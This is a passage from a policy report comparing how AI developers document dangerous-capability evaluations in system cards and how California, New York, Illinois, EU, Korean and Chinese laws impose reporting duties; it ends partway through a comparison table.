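In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers scored most of the tests independently, and all three then met to settle disagreements. They also gave each company's safety team a chance to object.

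Some of STREAM's criteria are alternatives, so no test has to meet all 28. On one laboratory-protocol test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, but on a set of long biology questions it met 8 of 22. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

The companies could have documented their tests better by copying one another. Of 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of those were met in full. No report met the other seven, even partly. No report included an example question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's ability, or a concrete statement of what results would have led to a different conclusion.

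Such gaps can change how a reader understands a result. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so its charts showed improvement but not how capable the model was. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favored Gemini, because the humans had taken a harder version of the test.

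OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on that virology test, the same as its predecessor o1, in a format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must pick every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a nine-point improvement that did not show up in the easier one. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI had not ignored it, but readers of the report could not see the problem.

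Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no example question, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a complicated procedure. The small number of questions also left a wide margin of error.

Reed and colleagues scored only three reports, in one area of risk, from companies that were already among the most open. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, which did not exist when the companies wrote the reports. The scores therefore measure how far the reports fall short of a new ideal, not how good the underlying tests were. Reporting has since improved in some places. OpenAI's card for Astra gives a warning level for each of its four main biology tests, which is part of what the 2025 reports lacked, but the levels alone are not enough to work out how many a model must cross to change its rating.

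### Nine developers compared in 2026

The broadest recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's index, which was published in July 2026 and covers evidence up to June 3. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collected evidence on 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew. The evidence sheets are more useful here than the grades because they list what each developer disclosed about the tests of its flagship model.

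| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Misalignment | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Not mentioned |
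| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Reported | Reported | Not mentioned | Reported | Reported with misalignment |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | Ordinary benchmark score only | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
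| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Developers that report their tests give very different amounts of detail. Anthropic's account of its tests on automated AI research is 19 pages long. The evidence for Grok 4.1 in every area comes from three pages, which compare its scores with those of other models but assign no danger level. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro covers all five areas on one page and refers readers to a longer report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, so readers need both documents to learn how Google tested the newer model.

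None of the nine mentioned an independent expert review of the company's own safety evaluations. Outside testing was more common, but running separate tests on a model does not show whether the developer ran its own tests properly.

The experts gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment. Meta got a D+, xAI a D- and the other four an F. The index warns that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it must assume companies' official statements are true. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators. Only five companies answered the institute's survey, so the other four had less chance to fill gaps in their public documents.

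Some Chinese companies may also give officials information they don't publish. China's national rules require security assessments before deployment, but the institute found no binding national rule that explicitly addresses frontier risks such as weapons development or loss of control, so filings with Chinese regulators may not contain the missing tests. The gap dates back to at least July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's earlier evidence sheet, *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), listed no biology or chemistry tests for DeepSeek's R1.

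Scores from different companies remain difficult to compare even when the companies report the same test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) identifies missing detail in public reports as one obstacle to comparing models and tracking changes over time. Free Systems' website *Model Cards* presents system cards as trading cards to make them easier to compare and their gaps easier to find.

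### Scores for frameworks and general openness

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the policies meant to govern the tests. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

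SaferAI included system cards in an earlier assessment but left them out of this one, partly because their depth varies so much, even between models from the same company, that they were hard to score consistently. The study therefore shows what companies promised in writing, but not whether they kept those promises or whether the promised tests were any good.

The choice of documents also affects the rankings. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, while the Future of Life Institute, which considered much more than frameworks, put Google well ahead of Meta. Stelling and colleagues used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third.

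*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures openness more broadly. This third edition of the index scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 41, down 17 points from the previous year but four points above the first edition in 2023, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers had replaced some indicators and made others stricter, so the fall doesn't prove that companies had become that much less open.

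IBM scored highest. The index also covers matters such as how companies acquire training data, so a high score does not mean that a company documents dangerous-capability tests well. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports and six, including Anthropic and xAI, whose reports the researchers prepared. The index covers models from 2025, such as Claude 4, o3 and Grok 3, so it does not cover the cards that came out in 2026.

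*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) counted safety-related keywords in the documentation of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. How often the keywords appeared depended mostly on who had made the model. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how thorough its documentation was, so demand from users did not seem to improve it. Keyword counts don't measure the quality of a safety section, but the study also found that many of these sections gave general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without naming a test or describing when the safeguards failed.

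### Late, missing and thin system cards

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet. On April 9, Fortune (2025) reported that the company still hadn't published a model card, and that critics saw this as a breach of promises it had made to the White House and at an international summit. Google then published a six-page document, which Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called "meager", Fortune reported. He also called the delay worrying. Google denied breaking its commitments and said a more detailed technical report would follow when the final version of the model became fully available.

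The report that Reed and colleagues later scored came out on June 27, about three months after the launch. No chemical or biological test in it met more than 5 of the 19 applicable criteria. Customers had used the model for weeks before they could read anything about its dangerous capabilities, including the early warning about cyberattacks.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). Its framework had promised to share evaluation results, according to Stelling and colleagues. xAI did publish a card for Grok 4.1 that November. This was still the card the Future of Life Institute assessed in June 2026, when xAI also failed to return the institute's survey for the first time.

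Meta's publications from 2026 show that it is getting faster at documenting its tests. It launched Muse Spark on April 8, the day Fortune (2026) reported on the model. On the same day, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented a safety report on Muse Spark as part of the company's new approach. But the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated April 28, 20 days after the launch. It has more than 50 pages on biology and chemistry, cyberattack and loss of control.

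The next two reports both announce the release decision. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), from June 3, covers a variant of the model. Meta argued that the variant might strengthen existing abilities but brought no new kinds of risk, so the protections already in place were enough. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), from July 9, concluded that safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower" in every area. Relying on earlier work makes sense for a small update if the developer gives outsiders enough evidence to check that the update is small.

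OpenAI published cards for GPT-5.5 and Astra in 2026, and Anthropic published them for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.5. These are among the most detailed available, though the GPT-5.5 card omits manipulation. Google used an older report to document Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is a less serious problem than the absence of any card in March 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had still not documented dangerous-capability tests of the flagship models that the institute examined.

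Whether a card is late can depend on what counts as a release. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026, but initially limited it to "trusted partners" at the US government's request. The public launch followed on July 9 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*). A card published between the two dates would have been late if the preview counts as the release, but not if the public launch does.

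### Reasons for withholding detail

Security is the strongest reason for leaving details out of test reports. A test question about growing a dangerous virus could help someone trying to grow one, and so could a precise account of how testers got the model to answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this the "transparency-security trade-off". Reed and colleagues suggest removing the most sensitive words, such as the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI did when it published biology test material in 2024. A developer could also give the full details to an independent third party, who would confirm publicly that the tests followed good practice. STREAM accepts such a confirmation in place of details withheld as sensitive.

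Security doesn't explain most of the omissions, however. An attacker would gain little from knowing how many questions a test has or how human experts scored on average. All three 2025 reports, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, used a form of the same virology test. Only Google left out the human baseline, and only Google published confidence intervals. If each company could safely publish what another left out, the omissions probably had some other cause.

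Developers may also fear that published questions will end up in training data, where later models could memorise the answers. This is a good reason to keep most of a test private, but publishing a single example would reveal little and would show readers what kind of skill the test measures.

Trade secrets are a plausible reason for vague accounts of elicitation, since a method that draws more ability out of a model may be worth money. A company can still describe a confidential test without publishing its contents, as OpenAI did in its card for GPT-5.5. One test of AI research used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, and another used a large internal code repository. Outsiders cannot repeat these tests, but they know roughly what the model had to do.

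Time pressure can explain a late card, because testers sometimes have very little time before a release and may also have to write up the tests. Google's argument that a fuller report should wait for the final version is weaker, because the public was already using the model. Time pressure also doesn't explain why a detail is still missing months later. Reed and colleagues point out that a developer could fill some gaps by copying the number of questions or the human scores from the paper that introduced the test.

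OpenAI gave a different reason for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Developers cannot write a long report on every minor product, so they need some threshold for when to write one. The problem is that OpenAI decided for itself whether the model met that threshold.

Companies may also prefer to weigh all the evidence together rather than set thresholds, because the science is young and no single score is enough to determine how dangerous a model is. Reed and colleagues accept this and do not ask for binding limits. They want developers to publish in advance an example of evidence that would suggest a much higher risk, and to revise it if they learn something new. Such an example would have answered Mowshowitz's question about Anthropic's biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2.

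Detailed promises can also expose a company to legal liability, because breaking a precise promise is easier to prove than breaking a vague one. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this risk but see it as part of the accountability that safety frameworks are meant to provide.

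## What a reporting duty is and which laws impose one

For years, a developer that left a test out of its system card risked little more than criticism. A reporting duty makes some omissions illegal. But the term "reporting duty" covers several activities, and a company can do some of them without showing any official a test result.

### Five kinds of reporting

"Reporting" can mean publishing a document, filing one with a regulator, keeping records for inspection, notifying the authorities of an incident, or giving officials access to a model. For example, a law could require a developer to publish a test result such as GPT-6 Astra's score of 55.8% on OpenAI's virology questions, to file it with a regulator, or only to keep a record of it for inspection.

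OpenAI published that score in a system card. SB 53 lets a developer use a system card as its transparency report if the card includes the required information. The developer only has to publish the report on its website, where officials see the same information as the public. No state office has to receive, read or approve it.

A filing goes to a particular office and can include details too sensitive to publish. Under the EU's Code of Practice, for example, a developer sends the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report with its test results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. SB 53 requires a much narrower filing. Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the summary could give the conclusion without the score behind it.

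A record-keeping duty leaves test results with the company. If a developer blacks out part of a document it publishes under SB 53, it must keep the full version for five years, according to AGORA's copy of the law. The law does not give Cal OES the power to request the full version, though the state's Attorney General could seek it in a lawsuit. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful models to keep technical documentation that includes their evaluation results and to give it to the AI Office on request.

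A developer has to send an incident notification only after an incident occurs, so alarming test scores alone don't require one. California's reporting form has to cover only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use was involved. OpenAI would include Astra's virology score only if it thought the score helped explain the incident.

Officials with access to Astra could ask it the virology questions themselves and compare the results with OpenAI's figure. None of the three state laws gives them this access. The European Commission can demand it under the AI Act, while US federal testers depend on voluntary agreements.

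A legal duty gives a government detailed test results only if it requires developers to file enough detail, lets officials demand records, or gives them access to the model. EU law does all three, while California relies mainly on publication.

### When the laws take effect

SB 53 sets no general starting date, so California's default rule applied, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the date as January 1, 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed and replaced the original article and moved the start to January 1, 2027.

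Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the third state law of this kind (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) takes effect on January 1, 2027, but developers have until January 1, 2028 to adopt a safety framework and start hiring outside auditors. During 2027, a large developer's transparency report must summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, although Illinois does not yet require it to have one. California already requires one, so the gap should make little practical difference.

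The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to make models that were already on the market when the duties began comply. As of early December 2026, developers face binding duties in California and the EU and are preparing for those in New York and Illinois.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
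|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds, for models with a link to New York | Same thresholds as California | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
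| What triggers a report | Deployment; an incident; internal use, normally every three months | Same as California | Same as California, plus a yearly audit | Reaching the threshold; release in the EU; an incident |
| Who receives it | The public; Cal OES | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | The public; the state emergency agency; the Attorney General | The AI Office |
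| Deadline for the report on a new model | By deployment | By deployment | By deployment | By release, with a possible delay of 15 business days |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Confidentiality | Incident and internal-use filings exempt from public-records law | Same as California | Same as California; full audit reports also exempt | The Commission must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
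| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Who has to report

New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds as California. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model that will pass the computing threshold. Whether it counts as a "large" one depends on its and its affiliates' combined revenue in the previous calendar year.

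The revenue threshold matters more for safety testing, because only a large developer must publish a safety framework and summarise its risk assessments. A smaller frontier developer must still publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A start-up could train an extremely capable model before its revenue reached the threshold and lawfully release it without disclosing any tests.

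The main penalty clauses in all three laws also apply only to large developers. A smaller company that hides an incident breaks the law, but the law sets no fine. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to update these definitions, and could address the problem then.

New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. That probably excludes few major models, since companies offer them online. The law also exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in New York.

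The EU has no revenue threshold. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, explains that the AI Act's safety requirements bind every frontier company whose model reaches the EU's computing threshold and is deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants the company a waiver. The EU can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The start-up in the example above would have to report to the EU but would have only basic reporting duties in California.

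The laws also differ in which dangers they cover. The state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The EU's Code of Practice also covers harmful manipulation, so a test such as Anthropic's simulated influence campaign is relevant to the EU's duties. The states' definition covers manipulation only if it leads to one of those incidents. CSIS, a Washington think tank, concludes that the EU covers more models, risks and harms than any current state law.

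### Signing the Code of Practice

The AI Act sets out broad obligations to evaluate models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice describes in much more detail how a developer can meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, but Meta has not.

The Act gives a presumption of conformity to developers that follow European harmonised standards, which are technical standards prepared at the Commission's request. Until such standards exist, developers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. Lawyers sometimes say that signing the Code also brings a presumption of conformity, but a company that signs and then follows the Code badly cannot use its signature to prove that it has met its obligations.

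A company that refuses to sign the Code still has to obey the Act. The Commission expects it to explain how its own measures compare with the Code's, for example in a gap analysis, according to guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works. Meta, which refused to sign, could therefore have to hand over more than the companies that signed.

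### What starts the clock

The three state laws require a developer to publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. They count giving third parties access to a model as deployment, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Illinois also exempts access that is mainly for research.

This definition helps with cases like GPT-5.6, which OpenAI previewed to trusted partners 13 days before the public launch. If the partners were mainly testing the model, the preview was not a deployment. If they were using it for their own work, the preview was a deployment and the report was due on its first day.

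Updates are harder to judge because the state laws do not define a substantial modification. Instead, they require each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. A company that sets a high threshold will owe fewer reports, and a regulator would have to show that the company broke its own rule.

In the EU, a developer's first reporting duty can arise well before release. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold or learning that it will. This resembles the reporting system the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, though the EU notice need not include any safety test results. The Model Report is due by the time the developer places the model on the EU market. It can be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office has received an interim report and believes the developer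 is acting in good faith.

State deadlines for reporting incidents start at different points. California allows 15 days from when a developer "discovers" a critical safety incident. Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. New York's deadline runs from that same point or from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company that wanted to finish its investigation before reporting might argue in California that it had not yet discovered anything, but the New York and Illinois wording makes this argument much harder. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

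The EU deadlines depend on the harm. According to Kodama and Chen, a signatory has two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. California allows a developer to amend its initial report but requires no follow-up.

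### One system or a patchwork

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that the three state laws appear to be intentionally coordinated, with California's providing transparency, New York's adding an oversight office and Illinois's adding audits. The Center writes that together they form a "coherent compliance regime". Levi and colleagues, who advise companies at the law firm Skadden, instead see the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork.

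The wording of the three laws supports the Center's view. Their definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and frontier developer are nearly identical, and one system card can serve as the transparency report in every state. Their administration is a patchwork, however, because from January 2027 a developer may have to report a single incident to Cal OES, New York's new office, and both the emergency agency and the Attorney General in Illinois. The 72-hour limit will then be the practical deadline for any company that operates in all three states, so California's 15-day limit will have little effect.

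Each state law also lets the state accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own incident reporting, if the federal requirements are at least substantially equivalent. New York would still require copies of the federal reports. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its whole act, but only if the substitute also required independent audits.

### Who can read the filings

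All three states exempt critical incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks from their public-records laws. California's legislature justified its exemption by finding that releasing these documents could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Cal OES must also limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff who have a specific need to know their contents.

Secrecy makes it easier for a company to admit a weakness without revealing it to attackers. It also keeps outsiders from knowing whether a year had no incidents or companies failed to report them. The states will publish only anonymised totals and some general information. California's first report is due on January 1, 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's by January 1, 2029. With so few frontier developers, even anonymised details could identify a company, so these reports may have to be vague.

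Officials can share some filings with one another. California may pass incident reports to its legislature, its governor, other state agencies and the federal government. New York's law explicitly lets its AI office also share the internal-use summaries with any government body it chooses, and the recipient must keep them out of public-records disclosures. The sharing clauses in the California and Illinois laws do not cover those summaries. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes using an existing financial regulators' platform as a secure channel between states. New York is well placed to do this because its AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services.

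New York's new law contains a small drafting error. The clause that exempts internal-use reports from public-records requests cites section 1421, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. The legislature clearly intended to keep these reports confidential, since another clause requires a confidential way to submit the summaries, but a requester might still challenge the exemption in court.

The offices are also new to this work. New York's office announced its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By mid-November it had opened registration for large developers, who must register by January 1, and the state's Attorney General had announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The registration statement covers owners,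 addresses and contacts, but not tests. Large developers will share the office's running costs, and Illinois has a similar arrangement.

New York's office can, however, make rules. The law invites it to consider further reporting requirements, such as having developers send it their safety frameworks. New York's reporting duties could therefore become stricter than California's without new legislation.

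### What a violation costs

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, since every large developer takes in more than $500 million. New York and Illinois have the same maximum for a first violation but allow up to $3 million for each later one. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. New York and Illinois can also charge a developer $1,000 a day for a missing registration statement, or $365,000 for a full year.

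The maximum European fine rises with a company's turnover. For a developer with €10 billion in yearly turnover, 3% is €300 million, a serious sum even for a frontier developer. The largest American fine for one missing report, by contrast, might be less than the cost of the tests the report should have described.

These figures somewhat understate the pressure on developers. A company can commit several violations at once, and all three state laws treat breaking its own published framework as a violation. A public finding that it misled the state about catastrophic risk could also drive customers away. But a developer that weighed only the fine against the cost of delaying a major release would have little reason to wait.

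### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies whose AI systems reach a computing threshold, which the government set at 10^26 operations, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. They must also have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. On paper, this gives the government more information than SB 53 does, because the filing is not limited to risks from internal use, but the sanctions are much weaker. A company that ignores an order to correct a violation faces a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

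China imposes a reporting duty based mainly on whether a service offered to the public could shape opinion or mobilise people, rather than on computing power or revenue. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, providers of such services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, companies complete this process before a public release, so officials see test results earlier than American state officials do.

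The assessment results that Chinese officials see mostly concern the content of a model's answers, including banned political material and discrimination, rather than frontier risks such as weapons development. The measures also exclude systems that a company does not offer to the public in China, so a small chatbot may need an assessment while a much more powerful model that only employees use does not.

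### When a developer has met its duty

Because reporting duties vary, a company can truthfully say that it "reports its safety tests" and still fail to comply with the law. A stricter standard has five conditions: the developer ran the test, it recorded the test, the record includes the required items, the record reached the right office or the public on time, and its contents are true and checkable.

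The state laws require a large developer to describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities in a framework, and then to follow it. They do not prescribe any tests, so whether a developer had to run a particular test often depends on what it promised in its framework. A developer with a vague framework has a weak duty. The EU's Code requires evaluations directly and sets standards for the teams that carry them out.

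Test results have to be recorded before anyone can summarise or audit them. If staff discussed a worrying result but never wrote down the model version or the number of attempts, a later summary will have to rely on memory for those details. The required items vary by law and by document, so a record that is complete under California law can still lack items the EU requires.

The law also determines how a developer must deliver a report. The duty to send Cal OES a summary of internal-use risks is separate from the duty to publish a transparency report, so a developer cannot meet the first with a system card on its website, however thorough, or the second with a confidential filing. Timing alone can determine whether a developer complied. Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, and dated its full safety report on the model 20 days later. If the model was above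 the threshold, Meta complied on time only if something it had published by launch day contained the required summaries.

The state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements but excuse those that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith. An honest report of a weak test can therefore be lawful even if the model later proves far more dangerous than its test score indicated.

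California's SB 53 does not require a company to publish enough for an outsider to verify its claims. The EU can compare a report with the developer's documentation or the model itself, and Illinois auditors will be able to see unredacted versions from 2028. In California, verification depends largely on employees who know what the tests found. The law protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they tell the Attorney General or federal authorities that their company has violated SB 53.

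## Whether published system cards contain what the laws ask for

Officials usually have only a company's documents, although whistleblowers can tell them what those documents leave out. In California, the document is usually a system card, because SB 53 lets developers put the required information there. The EU's Code of Practice lets a developer send its Model Report as a public link, so a system card could also serve as that report if it contained everything on the Code's much longer list of required information.

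### The transparency report in California

Every frontier developer, regardless of revenue, must publish seven facts about a new or substantially modified model. AGORA's copy of the law lists them as the developer's website, a way for people to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. None of these concerns a safety test, so a smaller developer could comply without reporting any safety testing. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes this version of the report as "high-level".

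Large developers must add summaries of four more things:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that they carried out under their safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- any other steps they took to follow the framework for this model

The California statute requires only summaries of the assessments in the reports, and it doesn't define "summary". A law firm's guide, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*, states instead that the reports must include the assessments themselves. A company that used no outside evaluators could satisfy the clause on them by saying so in one sentence.

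A developer can meet the duty by publishing the required information "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card". The law treats the seven facts and the four summaries separately, so a card can satisfy one part but not the other. A short card with every item would comply, but a 200-page account of hacking tests would not be enough if the developer had never published which languages the model supports. The developer could fix that omission with one line on its website.

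Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rated SB 53's transparency as "partial". It credited the law with a large volume of disclosure but criticised it for not requiring red-teaming or independent audits, and concluded that it provides only "disclosure of intentions". That conclusion is fair to the safety framework, in which a company describes what it plans to do, but too harsh on the transparency report, in which a large developer also has to summarise what it found.

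### The Model Report in Europe

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* compares the Model Report to a model card. Both cover the same subject, but a Model Report should also contain much of the working material that a company normally leaves out of its card.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code's safety rules, contains the full list. The list begins with a description of the model, including its architecture, its training, the versions in use and how they differ. The developer must also explain how it intends the model to behave, which topics the model should refuse, and what the model's system prompt is (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything). A link to a published specification is enough for this part.

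The developer must then justify its decision to go ahead, explaining in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and what safety margin it has allowed. It must also name the foreseeable conditions under which this reasoning would fail, and describe how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. Reed and colleagues found in 2025 that system cards usually do a poor job of describing the conditions that would change a company's conclusion. The nearest public equivalent to what the Code requires may be Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, but Anthropic published that separately from its system cards.

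The Code's requirements on test results are also much stricter. A developer must provide all results relevant to the risks and explain how it ran and scored each test, how it drew out the model's ability, and how the scores compare with human baselines and with other versions of the model. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any transcript that affects its understanding of a risk.

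The Code requires developers to describe their elicitation and also sets a standard for it. Testers should use state-of-the-art methods and match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies' documents with this standard. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it recorded that Anthropic had used flexible limits on the amount of text the model could generate in hacking tests, and had reported some weapons tests by whether the model succeeded within five attempts. A regulator can use these details to judge how hard the testers tried, but not to establish whether a determined attacker could get more out of the model.

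A Model Report must also describe the access and resources that internal and outside testers had. It should include or link to the outside testers' reports where confidentiality allows, and explain why the developer chose those testers. A developer that used no independent evaluator has to show that it qualified for an exemption. According to Kodama and Chen, the Code recommends giving testers at least 20 business days with a model before release. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. That does not prove a breach, because the 20 days are a recommendation and other evaluators may have had longer. But a Model Report would have to disclose how much access Apollo had, whereas a California summary could probably just name Apollo and describe its role.

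The Code also requires the developer to outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, how future versions may differ, and what new protections it plans. The developer must also report changes that affect risk beyond the model itself. One of the Code's examples is a chain of thought that becomes harder for people to read. System cards sometimes include such warnings, but California does not require them.

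The two documents also have different update rules. If a company discovers three months after deployment that an important test was flawed, SB 53's reporting clause doesn't require it to publish an updated report. Under the Code, the company must update its Model Report whenever it has good reason to think that its justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or a near miss. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one.

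Even this list leaves companies a lot of freedom. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers' biological tests are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It also finds that developers give less consistent attention to trusted-access programmes, in which selected customers get a model on special terms. A report that covered only a model's public version, such as Claude Fable 5.2, could leave out a restricted version such as Mythos 5.2.

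### Two cards against the clauses

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) goes through the third draft of the Code measure by measure and collects relevant excerpts from companies' public documents. An excerpt shows that a company addresses a subject, but someone still has to judge whether the company says enough about it.

The table shows whether two system cards from 2026 contain what the laws require. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is among the most detailed available, while Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro covers its dangerous-capability tests on one page. The comparison leaves out the seven product facts and assumes both models are above the legal thresholds.

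| Clause | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| California: summary of risk assessments | **Met.** Ratings for cyberattack, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement | **Met.** One page on five areas of risk |
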